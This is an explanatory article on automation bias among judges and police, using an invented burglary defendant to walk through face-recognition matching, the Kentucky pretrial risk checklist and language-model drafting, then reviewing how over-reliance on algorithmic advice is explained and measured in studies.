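# Automation bias in courts and public trust in police use of AI

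## What advice courts and police get from algorithms, and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, so that a person accepts its errors or misses what it leaves out. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying people in simulated cockpits. The same problem can arise in criminal justice, where police officers and judges now use software that lists faces resembling a suspect's, scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, or drafts a ruling. A person usually makes the final decision, but how much that protects a defendant depends on how carefully the person checks the output. Outsiders seldom see how careful that check was, which is one reason police use of AI is also a matter of public trust.

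### From a photograph to a ruling

Martin Cole is an invented defendant whom police suspect of a burglary because a camera filmed the burglar's face. His case combines the New York police's 2026 rules on face recognition with the bail procedure that Kentucky used between 2011 and 2013, and it ends with a judge who drafts with a language model.

The New York City Police Department's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes how the search works. A detective sends the picture of the unknown face, called the probe image, to a specialist investigator. Software compares it with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs and produces a pool of candidates. The investigator compares ears, hairline, scars and other features by eye, colleagues review the choice, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. The detective then receives a "possible match report", which includes a notice that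 the match alone does not amount to probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The detective must find other evidence before making an arrest. A federal judge in Kentucky similarly ruled in November 2026 that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest, as ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Once Cole is in jail, a pretrial officer, an administrative employee of the court, interviews him and works out a risk score. The officer calls a judge within 24 hours of the booking. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), an economist's study of Kentucky bail decisions, describes these calls. In eight recordings the state had put online, the officer gave the defendant's name and age, the charges, the risk information and an account of the incident that quoted the police report. The defendant is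 not on the line. The judge decides in a few minutes whether Cole must post money to go home. The only information the judge gets from the risk instrument is a rating of low, moderate or high.

Most American courts hold bail hearings in person, but *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that the decision also usually takes a few minutes. That decision can keep a defendant in jail before trial, as it did in the case of Keith White, which McKay (2025) recounts in *Who decides?*. Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested White in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

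Some months later Cole's lawyer asks the court to exclude the face match from evidence. The judge or a clerk has a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, summarise both sides' written arguments or draft a ruling. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judging, lists document summarisation and document assembly among the legal tasks for which people use or propose AI. The judge signs the ruling and is responsible for all of it, including any citation the model invented.

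People have to check each of these outputs differently. The face match concerns something that has already happened, so a detective can test it against an alibi, phone records or a witness. A judge can check a draft by reading the filings and looking up the cases, though this takes much of the time the draft saved. The risk score is harder to check because it concerns the future, and nobody on the telephone can know whether Cole will come back to court. The judge can ask only whether the officer answered the questions correctly and whether there is something about the case that they don't cover.

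### How a risk score is computed

A risk assessment instrument is a formula that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. One such instrument, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. The state's pretrial agency built it by running a regression on its own records. A regression is a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome.

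Suppose Cole moved to the area eight months ago and has a full-time job. He faces a Class C felony charge, has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and once missed a court date in a misdemeanour case. The score below uses the weights that applied from March 2011 to June 2013, which Albright reproduces.

| Question | Points at stake | Cole's answer | Cole's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months? | 2 if no | No | 2 |
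| Verified means of support? | 1 if no | Yes | 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 if yes | Yes | 1 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 if yes | No | 0 |
| Active warrant for failing to appear, or an earlier failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanour? | 2 if yes | Yes | 2 |
| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions? | 2 if yes | Yes | 2 |
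| Earlier felony convictions? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 if yes | No | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape? | 3 if yes | No | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | | **7** |

Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Cole's 7 makes him moderate risk, the same label the judge hears for a man with 13 points.

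A pending case counts for more than anything else on the list. If Cole had one, his total would double to 14 and he would be high risk. An outdated court record that still showed a closed case as open would have the same effect, and the judge could not detect the mistake from the risk level alone.

The weights have also changed. Before 18 March 2011, a pending case added 5 points and a missed court date added 4, the checklist had an extra question about a reference, and the high band began at 13. Under that version Cole, with a willing reference, also scores 7. With a pending case as well, he would score 12, which is still moderate. A man with that record would have gone from moderate to high when the checklist changed, even though his record had not.

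The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial instrument, works in much the same way. It adds up points for nine factors drawn from age and criminal history. Its developers derived the weights from about 750,000 observations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they apparently used logistic regression (the standard version of the method for yes-or-no outcomes) and rounded the results to whole numbers. COMPAS, a commercial instrument, is harder to classify because the company that sells it publishes little about how it works. Albright calls it a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum.

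Machine learning, in which a computer searches many possible formulas for the one that predicts best, seems to be rare in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one deployed example, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Much of what people call AI in bail and sentencing is therefore arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper. Findings about how judges treat a three-level risk label may not apply to how they treat a fluent draft ruling.

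### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report accuracy as the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later missed court or was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did neither. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (2021), a systematic review, found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. At 0.7, ignoring ties, a formula gives the wrong person the higher score in about three in ten such pairs.

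The percentage of correct predictions would look far better but be less informative. Desmarais and colleagues report that typically no more than 3% of released defendants are rearrested for a violent crime before trial. A formula that predicted no violent rearrests would be right at least 97% of the time, but it would miss every defendant who was rearrested for a violent crime.

The AUC is also limited because it measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A judge who hears "moderate" learns that Cole ranks above the low group, but not whether his chance of missing court is 10% or 40%. To know that, the judge needs the tool's calibration, meaning how well its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report it.

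People disagree about whether these figures are good enough. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group that once supported the instruments, called in 2020 for their abolition and described their output as "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais and colleagues, one of whom had helped to validate Kentucky's instrument, reply that the instruments should be compared with a judge's unaided guess, and that decades of research show statistical predictions to be more accurate. The reply is fair on accuracy, but it leaves open what happens when a judge uses a formula, because the judge may ignore a good one or follow a poor one.

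### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction estimates what will happen, while a recommendation is advice about what to do. Cole's "moderate" is a prediction. "Release him without money bail" would be a recommendation, and data alone can't produce it, because someone first has to decide how many missed court dates to accept in exchange for jailing fewer people. Albright illustrates this with Kentucky's scores. Using the same formula, a state could recommend leniency for everyone below 14 points, or only for those below 2 if it wanted fewer releases. Kentucky's legislature chose 14 as the cutoff in June 2011.

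Albright arranges decision systems on a scale with four positions. At the first, people decide with no algorithmic information. At the second they receive predictions, and at the third they receive predictions with recommendations. At the fourth, a rule based on the algorithm fixes the outcome. A face match fits the scale poorly because it proposes an identity and leaves the next step to the detective. A draft ruling is close to the fourth position because it is a recommendation with the reasons already written, which the judge can adopt by signing.

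The distinction matters when assessing how much judges rely on algorithms, because a judge can accept that Cole is a moderate risk and still reject the advice to release him. That judge may accept the formula and disagree only with the legislature's view of how moderate-risk people should be treated.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

The cockpit research split automation bias into two kinds of error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka defined an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated prompt without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

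One experiment in that report shows both. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six prompts that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

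Students with the aid did better overall in the experiment, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it, although the aid also led to a new kind of error. Overestimating the aid does not explain these errors, because the students put its reliability at about 82% when it was really 94%. They had a perfectly accurate instrument in front of them and often did not use it. A bail judge has no such instrument, which makes it harder for the judge to check the advice and for a researcher to say when the judge has erred.

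Professional pilots made these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Researchers have since studied the bias in medicine and other settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, though its size appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) presents as somewhat surprising.

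A detective commits a commission error by arresting Cole on the match even though his employer's records show he was at work that night. So does a judge who signs a draft that cites a nonexistent case. Omission errors leave less evidence. If the gallery has no arrest or parole photograph of the real burglar, he cannot appear on the list of candidates, and a detective who relies only on the list will not search for him. None of Kentucky's twelve questions asks about threats to a witness, so a judge who considers only the risk level may overlook a threat described in the police report.

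Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, places it at the opposite end of a spectrum from automation bias. For example, a judge might disregard every risk level in the belief that no formula can know a person, and then misjudge defendants whom the formula had ranked correctly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on the subject, objects to studies that assume uncritical reliance, because resistance is also common. Some of that resistance may be sound, since a judge who ignores a bad tool is not showing algorithm aversion in this sense.

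Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice mainly when it matches what one already believes, for instance about a group. In slides on the Kentucky bail study, Albright reported that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Selective adherence could explain this pattern, but we cannot tell from court records what the judges believed, and they may also have reacted to case details that the score did not cover.

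Justified reliance can look like automation bias from outside. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the standard from older automation research, which is that trust should match the aid's actual reliability. By that standard, a judge can have good reason to defer to a formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the formula's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε), where U is what only the judge can see, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. Departing from the formula improves accuracy only if U improves the judge's prediction more than ε worsens it.

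*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined bail cases in which judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges chose no better than at random. If such a judge confirms that the officer scored Cole correctly, finds nothing unusual in the police report and follows the recommendation, the judge has relied on the algorithm reasonably, even if Cole never comes back to court.

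## Why a decision-maker might over-rely, and how over-reliance is measured

A judge who follows a risk score without reading the police report may be short of time, or may have taken the score as a starting point and never moved far from it. The judge may also believe that a formula is more objective than a person, or want a justification if a release goes wrong. The decision looks the same in each case, but the remedy differs. For example, a lighter caseload would help a judge who is short of time but would do little for one who fears losing an election over a release.

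### Effort, anchoring and faith in machines

The simplest explanation for over-reliance is that people skip checking when it doesn't seem worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 papers on AI advice and report that people over-rely less when a correct answer matters to them. People take more care over an email to their boss than over judging the mood of a tweet. If people over-rely to save effort, they should accept more wrong advice as their workload grows and less when checking becomes quicker. They should also rarely follow advice after looking at facts that contradict it.

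Research outside the courts supports the first prediction better than the last. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, participants who spent less time and opened fewer pages chose fewer of the right applicants. This is only a correlation, and people with little interest in the task may both click less and choose worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also links less checking to more wrong acceptances, but it describes people who followed the computer even after opening enough information to see that it was wrong. A bail judge who did this would read about a threatened witness and still release the defendant because of a low score, an error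 that extra time would not prevent.

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates toward it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments that found it in jurors and professional judges. If anchoring explains over-reliance, a judge who settles on a decision before seeing the score should be influenced less than one who sees the score first. If the order makes no difference, something else explains the over-reliance. Some evidence comes from sentencing guidelines, which Albright treats as a simpler relative of risk scores. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that errors in calculating the recommended sentence affected the actual sentence. Anchoring could explain this, but so could ordinary deference to an official recommendation. Anchoring may also matter less in a bail call like Kentucky's, where the judge hears "moderate" and no number.

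The third explanation is that people think machines are objective. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, warn that bail software can project "a misleading appearance of scientific objectivity" and so make judges more willing to accept detention. A researcher could test this explanation by giving two groups identical advice, telling one it came from software and the other it came from a pretrial officer. If both groups follow the advice equally often, belief in the objectivity of machines is not the cause.

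That faith should also weaken when people learn that the system makes mistakes. In *Check the box!*, people who were informed about system errors checked somewhat more but did not make more correct choices. Excessive faith may add to automation bias, but people can show the bias without it, as the students in Skitka's flight simulation did.

### Blame

Bail judges have more to fear from releasing a dangerous defendant than from jailing a safe one. If a defendant robs a shop the week after his release, the judge's mistake may be in the newspapers. But if a jailed defendant would have come back to court without harming anyone, nobody finds out, including the judge, because he has no chance to show it while in jail.

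Albright builds a model on this difference, in which judges care only about damage to their reputation. The expected damage from setting money bail is d × J, where d is the chance that the defendant stays in jail and J is the damage to the judge's reputation from having jailed him. The expected damage from releasing him without money bail is m × B, where m is the chance that he misses court or is rearrested and B is the damage from being blamed if either happens. The judge sets money bail when d × J is smaller than m × B. If a defendant posts the money and then misses court, the judge's reputation doesn't suffer, because the stricter decision looks justified.

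Suppose the judge thinks Cole has a 20% chance of missing court or being rearrested, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if he has to post money. Suppose also that the judge assigns a penalty of 10 to the blame for a bad release and 3 to jailing Cole. The judge's expected penalty is then 1.5 for money bail and 2 for release, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature then recommends release for everyone at moderate risk, the judge can say that the release followed official advice, and the penalty for blame falls to 6. The expected penalty for release drops to 1.2, so the judge releases Cole, although nobody's estimate of his risk has changed.

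Judges may follow a recommendation because it gives them information or because it protects them from blame, and a policy change in Kentucky helps separate these explanations. Judges there could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the state added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. If the recommendation only conveyed information, adding it should have changed nothing. If it protected judges from blame, releases without money bail should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones. Albright finds that the bail records fit the blame explanation better. If blame matters, advice should also have more influence shortly before a judicial election.

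Albright's anecdotes also suggest that a recommendation to release can make leniency safer for an official, while a high-risk score can make it more dangerous. Judges in New York routinely said that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, though a law protects a judge from blame more than advice does. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

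A judge may read the whole file, think the advice is wrong and still follow it to avoid blame. The defendant suffers the same error, but this isn't automation bias in the usual sense because the judge did check. Training judges to check more carefully would not prevent it. Making people answer for their decisions might not help either. In the hiring exercise in *Check the box!*, participants who were responsible for the decision did not check more or choose better, although such an exercise can't reproduce a judge's fear of losing office.

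### Reasons to resist advice

Other pressures make judges less likely to follow the advice. Experienced judges may trust their own skill more than a checklist, and Raees and Papangelis list such confidence among the causes of under-reliance. Judges may also have aims that a risk score does not account for, such as punishment.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model how a judge's willingness to follow advice might change from case to case. In one version, this willingness rises with the share of cases that come with a score, because people like to be consistent and may ignore information they get only occasionally. In another, it falls as the judge receives more high-risk warnings, because the judge can respond to only a limited number. In a third, it falls each time the judge sees the algorithm make a mistake. All three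 versions are assumptions about behaviour, which they explore mathematically and in simulations.

Under the third version, judges deciding bail could come to distrust lenient advice while still trusting harsh advice. They will learn when a "low-risk" defendant disappears, but not whether a jailed "high-risk" defendant would have come back.

### When deferring is right

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whether a judge should defer to a formula depends on the balance between U, the relevant facts that only the judge sees, and the noise in the judge's own prediction. If the police report contains nothing unusual, the judge has no U to add and should defer to a well-built formula.

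Suppose the officer mentions that Cole missed his earlier court date because he was in hospital. The checklist still gives him two points for the absence, and a judge who defers to the score ignores a useful fact. Deferring is also wrong if the recorded facts, X, contain a mistake that the judge has reason to know about.

The hard cases are those in which a judge mistakes noise for useful information that the model lacks. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that this is a key problem in bail decisions. They trained one model to predict what judges would do, rather than what defendants would do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that following this model would have reduced crime more than the judges' real decisions did. A likely reason is that the model kept the judges' general approach but removed their inconsistency between cases.

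Some judges who override the algorithm use information that improves their decisions. Angelova and colleagues examined overrides and found that judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct. The study covered 62 judges, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it shows why telling judges to "use their discretion" could make some of them more accurate and others less.

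### Counting over-reliance

Imagine 100 cases in which an algorithm recommends one of two decisions. The advice is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30, and we know which. A judge decides all of them, first alone and then with the advice.

| | Alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions in the 70 cases where the advice is right | 45 | 51 |
| Right decisions in the 30 cases where the advice is wrong | 20 | 14 |
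| **Right decisions in total** | **65** | **65** |
| **Decisions that agree with the advice** | **55** | **67** |

Working alone, the judge agrees with the advice in 45 cases where both are right and 10 where both are wrong. With the advice, these figures rise to 51 and 16. Agreement increases by 12 cases, but accuracy stays at 65. A study that measured only accuracy would therefore find no effect, even though the advice led the judge to correct six decisions and to get six others wrong that would have been right without it. Those six new errors are over-reliance errors.

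Agreement alone is also a poor measure of over-reliance. This judge's decision matched the advice 55 times before the judge saw it. If a judge and an algorithm were each right in 95 of the same 100 cases, they would agree in at least 90 even if neither influenced the other.

Many experiments ask people for a first answer, show them advice and then let them change their minds. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor framework, where the "judge" can be anyone who receives advice (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases in which the first answer differs from the advice, and uses three measures. The results below assume that the judge changed a decision only to match the advice.

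| Measure | What it counts | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | Disagreements in which the person adopts the advice | 12 of 45, or 27% |
| Over-reliance | Disagreements with wrong advice in which the person adopts it | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| Under-reliance | Disagreements with right advice in which the person rejects it | 19 of 25, or 76% |

Over-reliance and under-reliance need to be kept separate because a single combined score could hide a trade-off between them. A warning that made a judge reject all advice would cut over-reliance to zero but raise under-reliance to 100%.

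Definitions of over-reliance vary, which makes studies hard to compare. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the papers they reviewed count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. By that count, the judge over-relied in 16 of 30 cases, or 53%. But in 10 of those cases the judge would have made the same mistake alone, so the advice can't have caused those mistakes.

Asking participants for an answer before they see the advice may also weaken the anchoring and laziness under study, because it makes them think first. A judge deciding bail usually gets the risk score before making a decision. Twenty of the 22 papers asked for a first answer at least once, and 20 relied on participants without relevant expertise.

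If a study doesn't record the judge's answer before the advice is given, a researcher can compare only the total number of right decisions with and without advice. In the wrong-advice cases, those totals would show right decisions falling from 20 to 14, so the advice changed at least six decisions from right to wrong. It could have changed nine, while the judge corrected three others for unrelated reasons.

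In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by the outcome of each case. Suppose the judge in the example could not tell good advice from bad. The best policy would be to follow it every time, which would give 70 right decisions instead of 65. A case-by-case count would record 20 over-reliance errors under that policy, even though the judge made no mistake in using the advice.

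They instead compare how often a person follows the advice in disagreements with how often an ideally rational person would. If the file always allowed the rational person to work out who was right, that person would follow the advice in 25 of the 45 disagreements and get 90 cases right, missing only the 10 in which the judge and the advice are both wrong. Our judge followed it in only 12, and so under-relied overall despite the six over-reliance errors. Someone who also followed it 12 times, but only when it was right, would get 77 cases right. The drop from 90 to 77 comes from following the advice too rarely, and the further drop to 65 from following it in the wrong cases.

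Separating the two losses is useful because urging the judge to trust the algorithm more addresses the first, while better information about when it fails addresses the second. However, a judge can never tell perfectly from real files when the algorithm is wrong, so 90 is an upper limit and researchers have to estimate what a rational person could have achieved.

All of these measures also require someone to know the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* says there is no independent standard for a court's legal decision, since only another legal procedure can assess it. The same article notes that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias. A bail prediction can be checked against whether the defendant returns to court, but only if the court releases him.

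### The outcomes that detention hides

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome, and the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it at a company that made small loans. When a human officer had approved a loan that software would have refused, the repayment records showed which decision was right, but when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

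When a judge goes against a bail recommendation, researchers can likewise check the recommendation if the judge released the defendant, but not if the judge jailed them. Court records also don't reveal over-reliance on harsh advice, such as when a false "high risk" label persuades a judge to jail a man who would have come back to court.

In an invented example of this gap, a court releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released miss court. If the court had released all 100, between 12 and 52 would have missed court, depending on how many of the 40 jailed defendants came back. A researcher might assume that the jailed defendants would have missed court at the same rate as the released ones, and estimate a total of 20. But if the judge jailed people because of information in U that really did indicate risk, they were riskier than their records suggest, and the estimate of 20 is too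 low.

Steging and Zbiegień used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically for extreme reasons such as escape or death. A program trained on those records without adjustment would learn that people whom judges consider dangerous almost always come to court.

The researchers compared five ways of handling the missing outcomes:

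- They kept the records as they were, as if every jailed defendant would have appeared anyway.
- They counted every jailed defendant as a failure to appear.
- They dropped the jailed defendants from the data.
- They dropped them but gave more weight to released defendants who resembled them.
- They gave each jailed defendant the outcome of the most similar released ones.

Nobody can verify the assumptions behind any of these methods. The choice of method sometimes changed the models' predictions more than the choice of machine-learning technique did. Two honest developers could therefore get noticeably different risk scores from the same court files.

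Kleinberg and colleagues had better information because their cases went to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The people lenient judges released show how some of the people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about their behavior. Their simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 42% without increasing crime. The method makes these figures far more credible than a simple comparison would, but they are still estimates of how people would have behaved under decisions that were never made.

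*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a method that can give only a range for an algorithm's performance when judges act on facts outside the data. To get a single figure, a researcher must assume that released and jailed defendants with the same recorded facts would have behaved alike on average, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The first assumption rules out judges making good use of unrecorded facts, which is a strong assumption when the question is whether judges add anything. A randomised trial can avoid part of the problem by comparing judges who have the algorithm's advice with judges who don't.

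### Aims other than risk

Even with complete data on outcomes, a researcher could not tell what a judge was trying to achieve. Suppose two judges both think a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. One releases him and the other sets money bail, because the second judge is more concerned about missed court dates and less concerned about needless detention. Neither has misjudged the risk. If the algorithm recommended release, the second judge's override would look like under-reliance, even though the judge agreed with its risk estimate.

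Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, because the researcher has left out part of what the judge values. The problem is worst in sentencing, where judges ordinarily consider retribution and deterrence as well as the chance of a new offence. Bail law often lets judges consider fewer factors. The judges whom Kleinberg and colleagues studied could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, but even they might have cared about racial inequity, or cared more about violent crimes than about other crimes.

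It is also unclear why a judge agrees with a score. A judge who jails a "high-risk" defendant may be following the score, or may want to punish him before trial and use the score as a justification. Asking judges to record a risk estimate separately from their decision would help distinguish these motives, if they answered honestly.

Judges' hidden aims can't explain all of their apparent mistakes. Rambachan used the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues but relaxed the assumptions about what judges want, and still estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

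## Experiments with written cases

In a written-case experiment, people read a short description of a defendant and say what they think will happen or what they would decide. The researcher randomly chooses which of them also see an algorithm's advice. Both groups read the same cases, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference. Court records rarely allow such a clean comparison, because courts that use a risk score also differ from other courts in their judges, laws and defendants. In many of these experiments, the researcher also knows what the defendant went on to do and can count right and wrong answers.

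Most participants are members of the public who do short online tasks for pay. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, see an advantage in this because judges bring the habits of their own courts and perhaps experience with risk scores, which would be hard to separate from the effect of the advice. However, results from the public may not hold for judges.

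### Telling good advice from bad

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people in the United States in June 2018. Each participant read profiles of 25 real felony defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each one would miss court or be arrested again. Each profile gave the defendant's age, sex, race, charge and criminal record. Roughly half of the participants also saw a prediction from a formula that Green and Chen had built for the experiment. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to that of the instruments American courts use.

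Participants earned a bonus for accuracy. Each prediction scored 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted chance and y is 1 if the defendant missed court or faced a new arrest, and 0 otherwise. When a defendant did neither, a prediction of 0% scored 1, a prediction of 50% scored 0.75 and a prediction of 100% scored 0. The formula's advice raised people's average score from 0.756 to 0.786, but the formula alone averaged 0.807. Of the people who saw the advice, 64% would have done better by copying it every time.

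The participants judged the formula's accuracy poorly. Each saw a different set of defendants, and by chance the formula did much better on some sets than on others, but participants' ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their own set. They also misjudged their own accuracy, and the more confident participants tended to predict worse. But nobody had told them what the defendants went on to do, so they could judge the formula only by whether its predictions looked sensible.

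Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, report a larger experiment from March 2019 in which some participants did learn each outcome straight away. 1,156 people predicted what defendants would do before trial, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each participant had 40 cases. The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups, and the table gives the average scores for four of those groups.

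| What participants saw | Bail cases | Loan cases |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The formula's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The formula's prediction, after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The formula's prediction, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *The formula alone* | *0.803* | *0.823* |

Learning the outcomes made people worse at using the advice. An outcome is always yes or no, and participants apparently responded by making more extreme predictions. In the bail cases, they predicted a risk of 0% nearly twice as often after the first case. Someone who learns that a defendant with a 30% risk came to court may conclude that the right answer was 0%, although 30% may have been a good estimate.

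Green and Chen also checked whether participants gave the formula more weight when it scored well. In the bail cases, none of the five groups with advice did. Three, including the group that learned the outcomes, gave it less weight when it scored well.

This is a strict test, because a good estimate can score badly in a single case. If the formula gives Cole a 30% risk and he misses court, its prediction scores only 0.51, even though no participant could have known he would miss it. Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by single outcomes for a similar reason. The averages are better evidence that people relied on the formula poorly. Groups that more often matched its prediction scored higher, which suggests that many of the participants' departures from it were mistakes.

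### Heavier reliance for some defendants

Green and Chen measured the formula's influence as (t − c) / (r − c), where c is the average prediction of people without advice, t is the average prediction of people with advice, and r is the formula's own prediction. Suppose people without advice give Cole a 30% risk, the formula gives him 50%, and people who see the formula's prediction give him 42%. They have moved 12 of the 20 points toward the formula, so its influence is 0.6. The average in the 2018 experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the formula more weight than their own judgement.

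When the formula predicted a lower risk than people would have predicted alone, it had the same influence for black and white defendants. When it predicted a higher risk, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. It raised predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small gap that could be due to chance. A finer analysis of each separate prediction put the increases at 7.7 and 6.4 points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The 2019 experiment found a much wider gap in influence. Among people who simply saw the formula's prediction, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants when it predicted a higher risk.

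This looks like selective adherence, since people accepted a harsh prediction more readily for black defendants. Double counting could explain part of it. The formula already included earlier convictions, so participants who raised the estimate after reading about a conviction counted it twice. Black defendants in the data had more convictions on average, so double counting would raise their predicted risk more.

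The 2018 data support both explanations. Race and earlier convictions were each associated with the formula having a stronger influence when it predicted a higher risk. But race made no significant difference to how participants departed from the formula's prediction once Green and Chen accounted for the criminal record. A judge who reads a risk score beside the record that produced it could count the record twice without holding any belief about race.

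### How far advice moves an answer

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 103 Americans, most of whom said they had served on a jury, to read 50 cases from Broward County, Florida, and predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction, with a note that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer.

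Participants changed only 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. They had already agreed with the program in 72% of cases, so they had no reason to change those answers. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they adopted the program's answer 340 times, or 23%, about three times the overall rate of change.

The researchers also report that advice had a stronger effect when it predicted no new crime. This lenient advice did change more answers, but participants were initially harsher than the program, so they disagreed with its lenient predictions more often (1,149 times) than with its harsh ones (309 times). The published totals imply that participants switched to the program's prediction in at most 23% of disagreements over lenient advice and about 26% or more of those over harsh advice, so harsh advice was at least as persuasive when participants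 disagreed with it.

In further versions of the experiment, participants learned the outcome after each case or earned money for accuracy. Neither change made them follow the advice more, but paying them to follow it did. Each version had only about 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Yes-or-no answers can also fail to show influence, because people may become much less sure of an answer without changing it. Another pair of experiments used COMPAS scores, which participants' answers could match or differ from by varying amounts. In one, 225 people recruited online predicted whether 40 Broward County defendants would commit another crime. Those who saw no score were right 54% of the time and those who saw the real COMPAS score were right 51%, a difference that chance could explain. A warning about possible racial bias did not significantly change accuracy either.

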